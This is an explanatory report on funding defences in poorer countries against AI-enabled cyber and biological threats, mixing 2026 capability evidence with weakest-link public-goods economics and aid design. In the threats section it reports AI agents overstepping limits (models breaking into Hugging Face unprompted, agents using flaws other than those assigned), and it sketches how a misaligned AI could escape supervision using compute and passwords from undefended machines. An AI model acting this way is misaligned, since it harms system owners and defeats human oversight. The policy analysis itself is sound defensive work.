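# Who should pay to protect poorer countries against AI-enabled threats

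## Why one country's weak defences concern other countries

Governments defend their people against computer intrusion and infectious disease mostly one country at a time, but both threats cross borders. An intruder who takes over a neglected server in one country can use it to attack a bank in another. An outbreak that local clinics mistake for an ordinary illness can spread to other continents by air. People in well-defended countries therefore depend partly on other countries' defences, and the countries with the weakest defences are often the least able to pay for better ones. Who should pay instead is an old question in global health, and it now matters for computer security too because AI systems can find and exploit weak points quickly and cheaply.

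Hardening means preparing systems and institutions before an attack so that they are harder to attack and quicker to recover. On a computer network it includes installing security updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping backups offline. In biology it includes early detection of outbreaks and DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA check who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous. A low-capacity country is one that lacks the money, staff or institutions to run basic cyber defence, laboratory oversight or outbreak detection. The term overlaps with "poor country" but is not identical, since a state can run a good disease surveillance service and have almost nobody guarding its networks.

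Data on the gap between rich and poor states are patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that drew on over 100 experts, reports that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure adoption rather than defence, but the two are linked because a ministry whose staff do not use AI cannot use it to find its own flaws, while attackers anywhere can use it against that ministry. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed government preparedness more directly. It found that, as of August 2026, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it covered had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The sample does not allow a comparison of rich and poor countries, but it suggests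 that most countries, not only the poorest, have weak reporting.

### The threats as of late 2026

AI models can now break into well-built computer networks without human help. To test AI models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

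The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation, but thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach similar ability during 2027. Once they do, no company will be able to cut off an attacker's access.

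Criminals have already started using AI to turn security fixes into attacks. In November 2026, Google's security researchers described a system they had found on an exposed server, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system compared popular web software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, then wrote and launched an attack, with nobody approving any step. This method works because fixes are public, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and use the changed lines to find the flaw, which remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that AI is shortening the time owners have to install updates.

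In October 2026 OpenAI set AI agents to work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. The agents produced 948 working exploits at about $1,279 each, along with a patch for every flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. When the ten-day exercise ended, the volunteers and companies that maintain Linux had fixed 61 of the flaws, and another 299 were at the stage of reports and public discussion. Organisations that update promptly benefit from a large number of fixes, but a provincial health office in a low-capacity country may have one systems administrator or none, and each fix it doesn't install leaves it with a publicly known weakness.

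Prompt updating now demands a lot of organisations. Haigh advised British ones to patch within hours, monitor continuously, and take offline any system they cannot patch or monitor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that none of this was new and that the protective tools already exist. Low-capacity countries mainly lack the people and money to apply these tools, and outsiders can supply at least some of both. Attackers have already found targets in such countries. The security company Kaspersky saw them use an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, according to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.

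The evidence on biology is more mixed. A 2025 laboratory study found that AI did not help novices with the hands-on work of handling viruses. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models give more accurate advice, so the study's result may reflect the limits of mid-2025 models more than a lasting barrier, although practical laboratory skill still matters a good deal. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has begun a biological weapons project by itself (Homeland Security News Wire, *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*). The nearer danger is that AI removes some of the obstacles for people who want to begin one.

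Armed groups with modest means use AI tools for conventional weapons. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in July 2026 that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several commercial AI systems for purposes that included designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In response to the biological risk, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. Few low-capacity countries could pay for anything on that scale.

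AI agents, meaning systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, can also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Agents depart from instructions in milder ways during ordinary research. In an early run of the Linux project, agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agent had used a different flaw from the one it was given. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

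### What hardening is for

Hardening defences has two aims. One is to stop people who use AI to do harm, whether thieves, terrorists or hostile governments. The other is to leave fewer openings for a misaligned AI system, one that uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Once outside supervision, such a system would need somewhere to run and some means of acting. It could get computing power and stored passwords from undefended machines, and materials from a laboratory supplier that never asks who is ordering. Human thieves already steal computing power in this way. In 2026, Google's incident responders dealt with several cases in which attackers broke into cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense, in some cases for more than $100,000 in a day.

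Most measures protect against both human criminals and misaligned AI, since a patched server is closed to either. But the threat of arrest deters some people and has no effect on software. Protection against misaligned AI also has something like a deadline, because the openings need to be closed before much stronger systems arrive, and work finished later loses a good part of its value. Geography matters less for misaligned AI than for human criminals, who often have a particular victim in mind. A misaligned AI could use any machine it can reach as a host, so a neglected university server in a low-capacity country would serve as well as one in California.

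A serious objection is that money spent on securing servers in poorer countries would be wasted in the case where the stakes are highest, that of a misaligned AI system able to improve its own design. If each improvement made the next one faster, the system might within weeks or months be far more capable than anything its developers had tested, and defences that had held against its predecessors would be useless. It could find flaws that no human had thought of, faster than anyone could repair them, or bypass the computers altogether by persuading and paying people. The result on Zero Energy, a cyber test that human experts took five months to design and build, gives the objection some support. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected it to remain a challenge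 for much longer.

Even if hardening could not stop a vastly superior AI system, it may slow down the weaker ones that come first. The delay gives people time to notice an intrusion, repair what it exposed, or hold back the next model. Zero Energy also supports the case for hardening, because the network that the Astra models broke into had withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones.

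OpenAI was less sure about its own model, Astra, and before release could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can build working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. Nobody has measured how much time hardening would gain. Hardening helps against misaligned AI only if progress is gradual enough for a few months to matter. If abilities jumped within days, it would protect only against human attackers, and a country deciding whether to pay for defences abroad could reasonably judge the expense on that benefit alone.

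### Why private actors spend too little

Companies tend not to pay for hardening unprompted, despite its value. Bengio and colleagues explain why, using the wider term "societal resilience" for a society's ability to resist shocks, absorb them, recover and adapt. They observe that its benefits are diffuse, so each party is inclined to underinvest.

Suppose a hospital group could spend $1 million on security and prevent $3 million of expected losses, of which only $600,000 would fall on the group itself. Patients, suppliers and other networks that an intruder would reach from the hospital's machines would bear the rest. The spending would be worthwhile for everyone together but would lose the hospital $400,000. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers likewise currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety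 policies* (2026) adds that the costs of precautions are concentrated on the firm that slows its development or pays for standby capacity, while its rivals gain from speed.

Most commitments to help society adapt to AI are small compared with investment in AI itself. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Societal Resilience Fund of $2 million. AISI gave seed grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to safeguard societal systems, and Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic impact. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is much larger, but it covers several causes, including technical work on AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone, and OpenAI's Stargate data centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

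Governments can correct the incentives of firms at home by offering tax credits, promising in advance to buy a product if someone develops it, or making companies liable for harm. They have much less influence over a hospital or a laboratory abroad. The government with authority there may reason as the hospital did, counting the protection of its own citizens but not the benefit to its neighbours. Economists analyse this problem with the weakest-link model.

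Donors have reasons to be cautious about resilience as a goal. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, so a donor would be relying largely on their record against other kinds of harm. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, raise the possible objection that talk of resilience can treat the technology as inevitable and shift responsibility to the people affected, who must then adjust. That objection has some force for a low-capacity country that neither builds frontier models nor profits much from them, and it is relevant to who should send the money as well as how much.

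### The forms that aid takes

A state that pays for another's defences usually does so in one of a few standard forms, including grants, which the recipient does not repay, and low-interest loans. Aid officials call these loans "concessional" because their terms are easier than a commercial bank would give, so part of each loan is in effect a gift. Suppose a state lends $100 million without interest, due in a single payment after ten years. If money could otherwise earn 5% a year, that repayment is worth 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about $61 million, today, and the lender has given away the other $39 million or so. The choice of form matters a good deal for hardening defences, because a finance ministry may hesitate to borrow for protection that largely benefits foreigners.

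Donors can pay a recipient directly or go through an intermediary. A trust fund is money that one or more donors hand to a trustee, often the World Bank, to hold and pay out for a stated purpose. A pooled fund combines money from several donors and allocates it under common rules, so that no single donor picks the projects. The same fund can be both, because "trust fund" describes who holds the money and "pooled fund" describes how its use is decided.

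Official development assistance (ODA) is an accounting category that cuts across these forms. The Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, sets the rules. Aid counts as ODA if it comes from a government or its agencies, goes to a country on the committee's list or to a recognised multilateral institution, and is concessional. For loans, only the part that amounts to a gift counts. The main objective must also be the recipient's economic development and welfare, and most military aid is excluded. A donor that secures a poorer country's networks chiefly for its own safety would therefore find it hard to justify reporting the spending as ODA. It may have to fund the work from a defence or health budget instead, where the spending competes with protection at home.

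## The economics of a weakest link and of paying for others' protection

A government that spends its own security budget on another country's defences expects this to make its own citizens safer. Whether it does depends on how different countries' efforts combine, which economists study as a problem of public goods. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, they tend to free-ride, waiting for others to pay, and the group ends up with too little of the good.

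### How separate efforts combine

Economists long assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as cuts in air pollution do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone. His best-known illustration is a low-lying island, Anarchia, whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, find both kinds in the fight against a single disease. Developing a vaccine is best-shot, because one success serves everyone, while vaccinating people is closer to weakest-link, because the country with the poorest coverage determines how much infection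 remains in the world.

Suppose two countries contribute g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 4, and let G be the shared benefit. The table shows G under each rule, and the new G if one country contributes one more unit.

| Rule | Formula | G at 1 and 4 | Smaller contribution rises to 2 | Larger contribution rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | G = g₁ + g₂ | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Weakest-link | G = min(g₁, g₂) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
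| Weaker-link (one example) | G = 2 ÷ (1/g₁ + 1/g₂) | 1.6 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Best-shot | G = max(g₁, g₂) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The weaker-link row is a special case of a general formula in Cornes and Hartley (2007), *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*: G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where β₁ and β₂ are weights and ρ controls how well one country's effort can replace another's. With ρ = 1 and weights of 1, the formula is the plain sum, and with ρ = −1 and weights of ½, it is the weaker-link row. G approaches the minimum as ρ falls further and the maximum as ρ rises far above 1.

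Hirshleifer found that people fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum, and most under best-shot. The weakest-link rule does better because an islander who skimps on his dyke floods his own house along with everyone else's. But pure cases are rare. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that most international problems are weaker-link or its mirror image, and they count pest control and protection against computer viruses as weaker-link.

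Free-riding can return as soon as protection depends even slightly on more than the smallest contribution. In one of Arce and Sandler's numerical cases, each unit of effort costs the contributing country 2. If one country contributes a unit, both countries get a benefit of 3, and if both contribute a unit, each gets a benefit of 4. After costs, each comes out 2 ahead if both contribute. If only one does, it comes out 1 ahead and the other comes out 3 ahead. If neither does, both get zero. So each would rather wait for the other to contribute.

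Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* points out a gap in the island story. If two people each own half of a square island, an owner who distrusts his neighbour can enclose his own land by building a dyke along the inland boundary as well as the coast. His dyke is then three times as long as the island's side instead of twice, so safety costs him half as much again, but he no longer depends on anyone else. A country does something similar when it spends more on securing its own networks and hospitals instead of other countries'. A self-interested donor therefore won't pay more abroad than the same safety would cost at home.

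### Who sets the level

Computer security was one of the first fields outside defence and the environment to which economists applied these rules. In Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, party i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. The probability that the system works is P, which rises with effort but by less and less. Under the weakest-link rule the expected payoff is

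P(min(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

If the other party's effort did not limit it, party i would raise its own effort until the benefit of one more unit equaled its cost, that is, until vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ, where P′ is the gain in probability from a further unit. A party with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, therefore prefers a higher level of effort. But effort above the other party's achieves nothing, so each matches the other only up to its own preferred level, and the party with the lower ratio sets the level for both. When protection depends on the sum of their efforts instead, the party with the higher ratio provides all the effort.

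If country A values a working system at 20 and country B at 2, effort costs each of them 1 per unit, and P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), then the risk of failure each country will accept is c/v, which is 5% for A and 50% for B. Under the weakest-link rule, both face a risk of 50%. The effort that is best for the two together satisfies (v₁ + v₂)P′(x) = c₁ + c₂, which would reduce the risk to 1 in 11, or about 9%. A would gain 6.5 from this change, after paying for its own extra effort, and B would lose 0.9. A could therefore compensate B several times over and still gain, which is the economic case for paying towards another country's defences.

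Varian also shows that a weakest-link system tends to get weaker as more parties join, unless they are all identical. Each new party adds another chance that someone has very high costs, and the party with the highest costs determines the outcome for all. With nearly 200 states, the least willing or least able is likely to be far from the average.

A and B may not reach even B's preferred level. If each expects the other to make hardly any effort, each does best by making hardly any too. Every common level from zero up to B's preferred one is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its effort alone. Brooks reproduces a textbook game that has the same structure in its simplest form. Contributing costs 1, and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. Each player gains 1 if both contribute, but a player who contributes alone loses 1, so two players who distrust each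 other will both stay out.

Hirshleifer thought that people would settle on the best of these equilibria. Cornes and Hartley reply that experiments have not supported him, and Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, review studies in which small groups sometimes reached the best outcome but larger ones did worse. It helps if players move in turn. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that players who did so behaved much as the theory predicts, while the behavior of players who chose at the same time matched it only partly. The first mover knows that the other will match a reasonable effort, so it has no reason to start low. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which players did not know how much they had to contribute to succeed, and found that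 pledges helped even when nothing enforced them. This uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one player's low contribution.

The law could try to raise the level of protection through strict liability, which makes a party pay for the harm that a failure causes, however careful it was. But if A must pay B's losses whenever the system fails, B gets the full value of 2 whether the system works or not, and so has no reason to make any effort. When efforts add up, A can do all the work instead, but under the weakest-link rule B's lack of effort leaves everyone with no protection.

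Varian shows that a standard of due care can succeed where strict liability fails. A court sets a level of effort, and a party pays the other's losses only if it fell below that level. Suppose the court chooses the jointly best effort from the example, which leaves a 9% risk, and A meets it. If B falls short, B bears A's potential loss of 20 as well as its own of 2. Below the standard, another unit of effort is worth at least c₁ + c₂ to B and costs it only c₂, so B raises its effort to the standard. It stops there because more effort from B alone would not lower the risk. Equilibria with less effort still exist, but the published standard gives both parties a common target.

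This is hard to carry over to states for two reasons. No court can reliably make states pay. B also ends up 0.9 worse off under the rule, so a poor country would have good reason to reject the arrangement unless somebody paid it to join.

### When a gift pays the giver

Whether such a payment makes sense also depends on how contributions combine. Jayaraman and Kanbur begin with goods whose supply is the sum of all contributions. If both countries already contribute and a rich one sends money to a poor one, the poor country raises its contribution by the amount of the gift and the rich country cuts its own by the same amount. The total doesn't change and neither country is better or worse off, which economists call neutrality. Neutrality fails if one country can supply the good more cheaply, and the money should then go to that country. For best-shot goods, Jayaraman and Kanbur concluded that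 the donor should provide the good itself rather than give money. Xu (2002), in *International best-shot public goods and foreign aid*, found a mistake in their best-shot analysis and showed that, with some preferences, the donor does better to pay the recipient to provide the good.

Under the weakest-link rule a gift can leave both countries better off. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, give a compact version of the argument. A rich country R and a poor country P share total wealth w, of which the poor country holds a share b. Each has the utility, or level of satisfaction,

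u = A·c^(1−a)·G^a, with G = min(gR, gP),

where c is the country's private consumption, A is a constant that only sets the scale, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the country cares about the shared good. A country with these tastes that could choose freely would spend a share a of its wealth on the good. The poor country will therefore contribute at most a·b·w. The rich country matches that amount, and without a gift G = a·b·w.

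Now let the rich country give money until the poor country's wealth is y. The poor country spends a share a of it, so G = a·y. The rich country has w − y left and must also spend a·y at home to match, which leaves it w − (1+a)·y to consume. In effect it pays twice for every rise in G, once through the gift and once through its own dyke. It chooses y to make

[w − (1+a)·y]^(1−a) · (a·y)^a

as large as possible. The answer with this kind of formula is always to devote a share a of the whole to the second item, so (1+a)·y = a·w, and y = w·a/(1+a). If the poor country already has more than that, the rich country gains nothing by giving. If it has less, so that b is below a/(1+a), the rich country gains by making up the difference.

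Suppose a = 2/3, A = 10 and w = 10, with wealth of 8.25 for the rich country and 1.75 for the poor one. The threshold is (2/3) ÷ (5/3), or 40%, and the poor country holds only 17.5%. Without a gift, G is two-thirds of 1.75, about 1.17. The rich country consumes the remaining 7.08 and has a utility of about 21.3, while the poor country's is about 9.3. The best gift is 2.25, which raises the poor country's wealth to 4 and G to 2.67. The rich country's consumption falls to 3.33, but its utility rises to about 28.7, and the poor country's rises to about 21.2. The rich country gains so much because it starts with plenty to consume and very little protection. At that point it would give up about 12 units of consumption for one more unit of G, but it has to give up only 2.5, made up of 1 for its own effort and 1.5 for the gift that induces the poor country to match it.

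These numbers overstate the case for aid because they assume a government wants to spend two-thirds of national wealth on shared protection, and none does. With a = 0.02, the threshold falls to just under 2%, so a rich country gains from helping a poorer one only if the poorer one holds less than that share of the two countries' combined wealth. Most low-income countries are well below 2% when paired with the United States, so the argument still holds, but it justifies much smaller gifts. The recipient also loses aid as it grows richer. If the poor country in the example grew from 1.75 to 2.75 by its own efforts while the rich one stayed at 8.25, the rich country's best gift would fall from 2.25 to 1.65, so the poor country would lose 0.6 in aid for the 1 it had gained.

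### Cash or equipment

A donor can give money or pay directly for part of the recipient's defences, which is an in-kind transfer. In the two-country model, both usually buy the same amount of protection. The recipient cannot spend donated equipment on something else, but it cuts its own defence spending once the donor has covered most of the need. In the example, a poor country given 2.25 in cash has 4, spends 2.67 on defence and consumes 1.33. Given 2.25 in equipment, it adds 0.42 of its own money to reach 2.67 and again consumes 1.33.

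Cash and in-kind aid give different results when the recipient is so poor that it would rather add nothing of its own. With a = 2/3, this happens below about 14% of total wealth. If the rich country has 9 and the poor one has 1, the rich country's best in-kind policy is to spend 3 at home and 3 abroad. This gives G = 3, with a utility of 30 for the rich country and about 20.8 for the poor one. With cash, the utilities would be 28.7 and 21.2. The donor therefore prefers to send equipment and the recipient would rather have the money, even though both care equally about the shared good and neither wastes anything.

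Lei and colleagues took their two-stage structure from Vicary and Sandler's 2002 article *Weakest-link public goods*, which showed that cash can be better for both sides when the two countries are equally efficient at producing the good. Caparrós and Finus add that the case for cash is stronger in models where the recipient can buy protection at a lower price than the donor can, as a country with low wages often could. But Jayaraman and Kanbur stress that a recipient can spend cash on anything. If the donor ties the money to disease control, it needs a way to punish a recipient that breaks the deal. A donor who cares about the people there will hesitate to cut them off, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma.

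Aid can also lower the recipient's costs, for example by supplying free security software or training staff. In the earlier example, B accepted a 50% risk because effort cost it 1 per unit. If outside help cut that cost to 0.25, B would choose a risk of 12.5% in its own interest, and nobody would have to check how it used the aid. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods*, found that when the parties do not know one another's costs, an improvement in even one party's likely costs benefits all of them.

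### A laboratory test

Lei and colleagues tested the model on 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in 2004 and 2005. Each student played 30 rounds with the same partner. One partner had the rich country's wealth and the other the poor country's, though the instructions called them only Type A and Type B. In each round, both could first send the other a gift, then divide what they had between private consumption and their own side of the shared good. Some pairs could give only cash and others only in kind. Inequality was either strong, with wealth of 8.25 and 1.75, or weak, with 6.25 and 3.75. These four versions involved 100 students, and the other 40 could choose between cash and in-kind gifts.

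The payoffs followed the formula above with a = 2/3 and A = 10, but students could give and contribute only whole units. This raised the predicted level of the shared good from 2.67 to 3, with a predicted gift of 3 under strong inequality and 1 under weak inequality. The table shows averages for rounds 11 to 30, after students had had time to learn.

| | In kind | Cash | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
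| Strong inequality: shared good | 2.77 | 2.46 | 3 |
| Strong inequality: net gift | 2.73 | 2.82 | 3 |
| Weak inequality: shared good | 2.20 | 2.42 | 3 |
| Weak inequality: net gift | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1 |

Rich players gave nearly as much as theory predicts, whether in cash or in kind. The level of the shared good still fell short in every case, and the form of aid mattered although in theory it should not have. Under strong inequality, in-kind aid produced more of the good because poor players who received cash consumed part of it. Under weak inequality, cash did better. Both players then had to contribute from their own funds, and they failed to match each other more often when aid was in kind, so some of the money went into the higher of the two dykes, where it added no protection.

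Donors who could choose mostly gave in kind. Under strong inequality they gave in kind 264 times and in cash 34 times, which suited the situation. Under weak inequality they still gave in kind 212 times and in cash only 67 times, although this lowered the two players' combined payoff by about 6%. Lei and colleagues suggest that donors like to control how recipients use their help. This is plausible, and officials who answer to taxpayers probably want that control more than students do.

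Each version of the experiment had between 10 and 18 pairs, so the differences between cash and in-kind aid are suggestive rather than firm, although two further sessions with changing partners gave consistent results. The experiment also left out conditions on gifts, theft, and recipients with more than one donor. A player with enough money could always produce the good, but low-capacity countries are also short of trained people. For them, the relevant finding is the one under strong inequality, which favours in-kind help.

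The largest omission from the dyke example is an attacker, such as a criminal or a hostile AI system, that can look for the weakest defence. This makes the weakest-link rule more realistic in one respect, because an attacker will choose the easiest way in. It also reduces what a single gift can achieve. For example, if three countries have defences of 1, 1.5 and 4 and a donor raises the lowest to 4, the attacker moves to the country at 1.5, and the shared level rises only to 1.5. A donor has to raise all the weak countries' defences together, or at least know how far behind the next-weakest one is.

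Varian models a contest whose outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If it is higher, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker carries on regardless. Suppose effort costs a defender 1 per unit and a working system is worth 20 to it, a ratio of 0.05. An attacker who would gain 5 from a break-in, and whose effort also costs 1 per unit, has a ratio of 0.2 and stays away. If AI cuts his cost to 0.2, his ratio falls to 0.04 and he attacks, even though the defender has done nothing wrong and its costs have not changed.

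The sketch is rough and has only one defender. Under Varian's assumptions, each additional unit of attack also does more damage than the one before, so an attacker would be more likely to use full force or not attack at all than to use just enough force. Regardless of these details, cheaper attacks can turn a country that was safe enough into a weak link without any change in its defences, and the results on Zero Energy suggest that the cost of attack is falling quickly.

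### Several donors and one weak country

The two-country model has a single donor, which receives all of the benefit to donors. In reality, many rich countries would be safer if a low-capacity country had better defences, and it makes no difference to any of them whose money paid for the improvement. Because their contributions add up, raising the weakest link is a summation good for donors, even though the protection itself follows the weakest-link rule. A rich country can therefore free-ride on other donors' contributions, although it cannot neglect its own defences and rely on those of others.

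The two-country model can be extended to several rich countries with 8.25 each, all of which depend on the lowest level of defence in any country. The poor country still has 1.75, and tastes are unchanged. A single donor gives 2.25, as before. Two donors deciding separately each give about 1.4, for a total of 2.8. Ten each give only 0.35, for a total of 3.5, so adding nine donors raises total aid by little more than half, even though they all benefit from it. If the ten agreed on equal gifts and kept to the agreement, each would give 0.56, for a total of 5.6. The shared level of protection would rise from 3.5 to 4.9, and each donor would be about 7% better off by the model's measure, even after paying its larger share.

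Real donors also differ in how much they have at stake. In Varian's model, when protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio pays for everything. This result assumes that each unit of effort costs the same however much a party has already spent, and in practice smaller donors do contribute something. But it suggests why the country with the most to lose often pays a large part of the bill while others who benefit pay little.

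Caparrós and Finus model an agreement between countries in two steps. Each country first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then choose the contribution that is best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Without payments between members, no coalition that raises the level of protection is stable, because it has to include the country that prefers the lowest level, and that country would do better by leaving than by contributing more than it wants to. If members can pay one another and the countries differ in the level they prefer, at least one coalition that raises the level is always stable. The payments have to give each member what it could get by leaving plus a share of any remaining surplus.

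One of their examples has four countries that attach weights of 4, 5, 5 and 10 to the shared good. If only the first three form a coalition, their combined gain from staying together is slightly negative, so no payments among them can hold the coalition together. If the fourth joins, it gains about 2.5 by staying in. The other three would gain about 1.2 in total by leaving, so the fourth can pay them that much and keep a surplus. The larger coalition is therefore stable even though the smaller one is not, which rarely happens when contributions simply add up.

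A coalition is easiest to hold together when most members want slightly less than the average level of protection and one wants far more, because that one will pay all the others. It is harder when several members want a high level. If one of these donors leaves, the rest still keep the level fairly high, so it loses little and saves its contribution. It is hardest when one member is far behind the rest, since that country demands the most compensation for catching up. But this is also when the countries would gain most from acting together, because the level they reach without an agreement is so low. Caparrós and Finus call this the paradox of cooperation, a term from research on environmental treaties.

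## How poorly defended computer systems abroad spread harm

Helping a poorly defended country makes a donor safer only if that country's weakness can lead to harm in the donor country. Harm can spread through computer networks by several routes, and the least protected country matters much more on some routes than on others. Much harm also reaches poor countries from abroad, where flaws in rich countries' software and criminals in middle-income states affect hospitals and banks.

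### Hijacked machines

Attackers often infect a computer without caring who owns it. They use it to send junk mail, to hide their location, or as part of a botnet, a group of infected machines controlled by one operator. A botnet can overwhelm a website with traffic. The owner of an infected machine may notice only a slow connection, and so has little reason to pay to remove the infection.

Cybercriminals, the computers they use and their victims can all be in different countries. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) quotes the example of an offender in Romania who controls infected computers in the United States and uses them to send spam worldwide, with links to fake websites in China.

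Some low-capacity countries have many infected machines. The *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, published by the international police organisation INTERPOL, includes data from the security company Fortinet, which recorded 40.5 million botnet detections in Cameroon in 2025. Only Angola had more in Africa, and the two countries together accounted for about three-fifths of the African total. However, each detection is an event, so one infected computer can produce thousands of them.

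### Payment networks and the Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves stole $101 million that Bangladesh's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They began with emails written to trick particular employees, according to the US Department of Justice, which later charged a programmer backed by the North Korean government. Once inside the network, they reached the bank's terminals for SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send payment instructions. From there they ordered the New York Fed to pay accounts elsewhere in Asia.

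The orders came from the bank's real terminals, so they looked authentic. According to PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*, which draws on the US criminal complaint, malicious software also interfered with the confirmations and records that might have alerted staff in Dhaka. The money then passed through US correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and forward their dollar payments. About $81 million reached the Philippines. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it.

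Although the payments ran through New York, Bangladesh lost the money. Two officials of its central bank said that the New York Fed and SWIFT bore some of the responsibility (Fortune's *Bangladesh Says NY Fed Responsible for Country’s Missing $81 Million* (2016)). Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the $81 million, returned only $68,000 that month. Philippine courts convicted some of its officials, and a Dhaka court has ordered the confiscation of the whole sum (BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist*). Bangladesh is also suing RCBC in New York, where an appeals court let the case go ahead (Prothom Alo's *BB reserve heist*). Police investigators in Dhaka missed their deadline for a report in July 2026, and the court postponed it for the 96th time (Daily Observer's *Probe report on BB reserve heist deferred for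 96th time* (2026)).

The theft shows that thieves can use a poorly defended bank to send forged orders through the world's main payment system. It is weaker evidence that rich countries are harmed. The main risk to them was a loss of trust rather than money, because banks that cannot tell forged orders from real ones have to delay or refuse payments. One theft of $101 million did not cause this, but thefts from many banks in the same week might.

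### Shared software and cloud services

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) worries that many financial institutions could fail at the same time. Banks everywhere rely on much the same operating systems, cloud companies and payment networks, so a flaw in one product can expose all of them at once. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (May 2026) warned that AI cuts the time and cost of finding such flaws, and that attackers can exploit them faster than defenders can repair them. If several institutions fail together, customers may lose confidence, payments may stop, and banks short of cash may have to sell assets at low prices.

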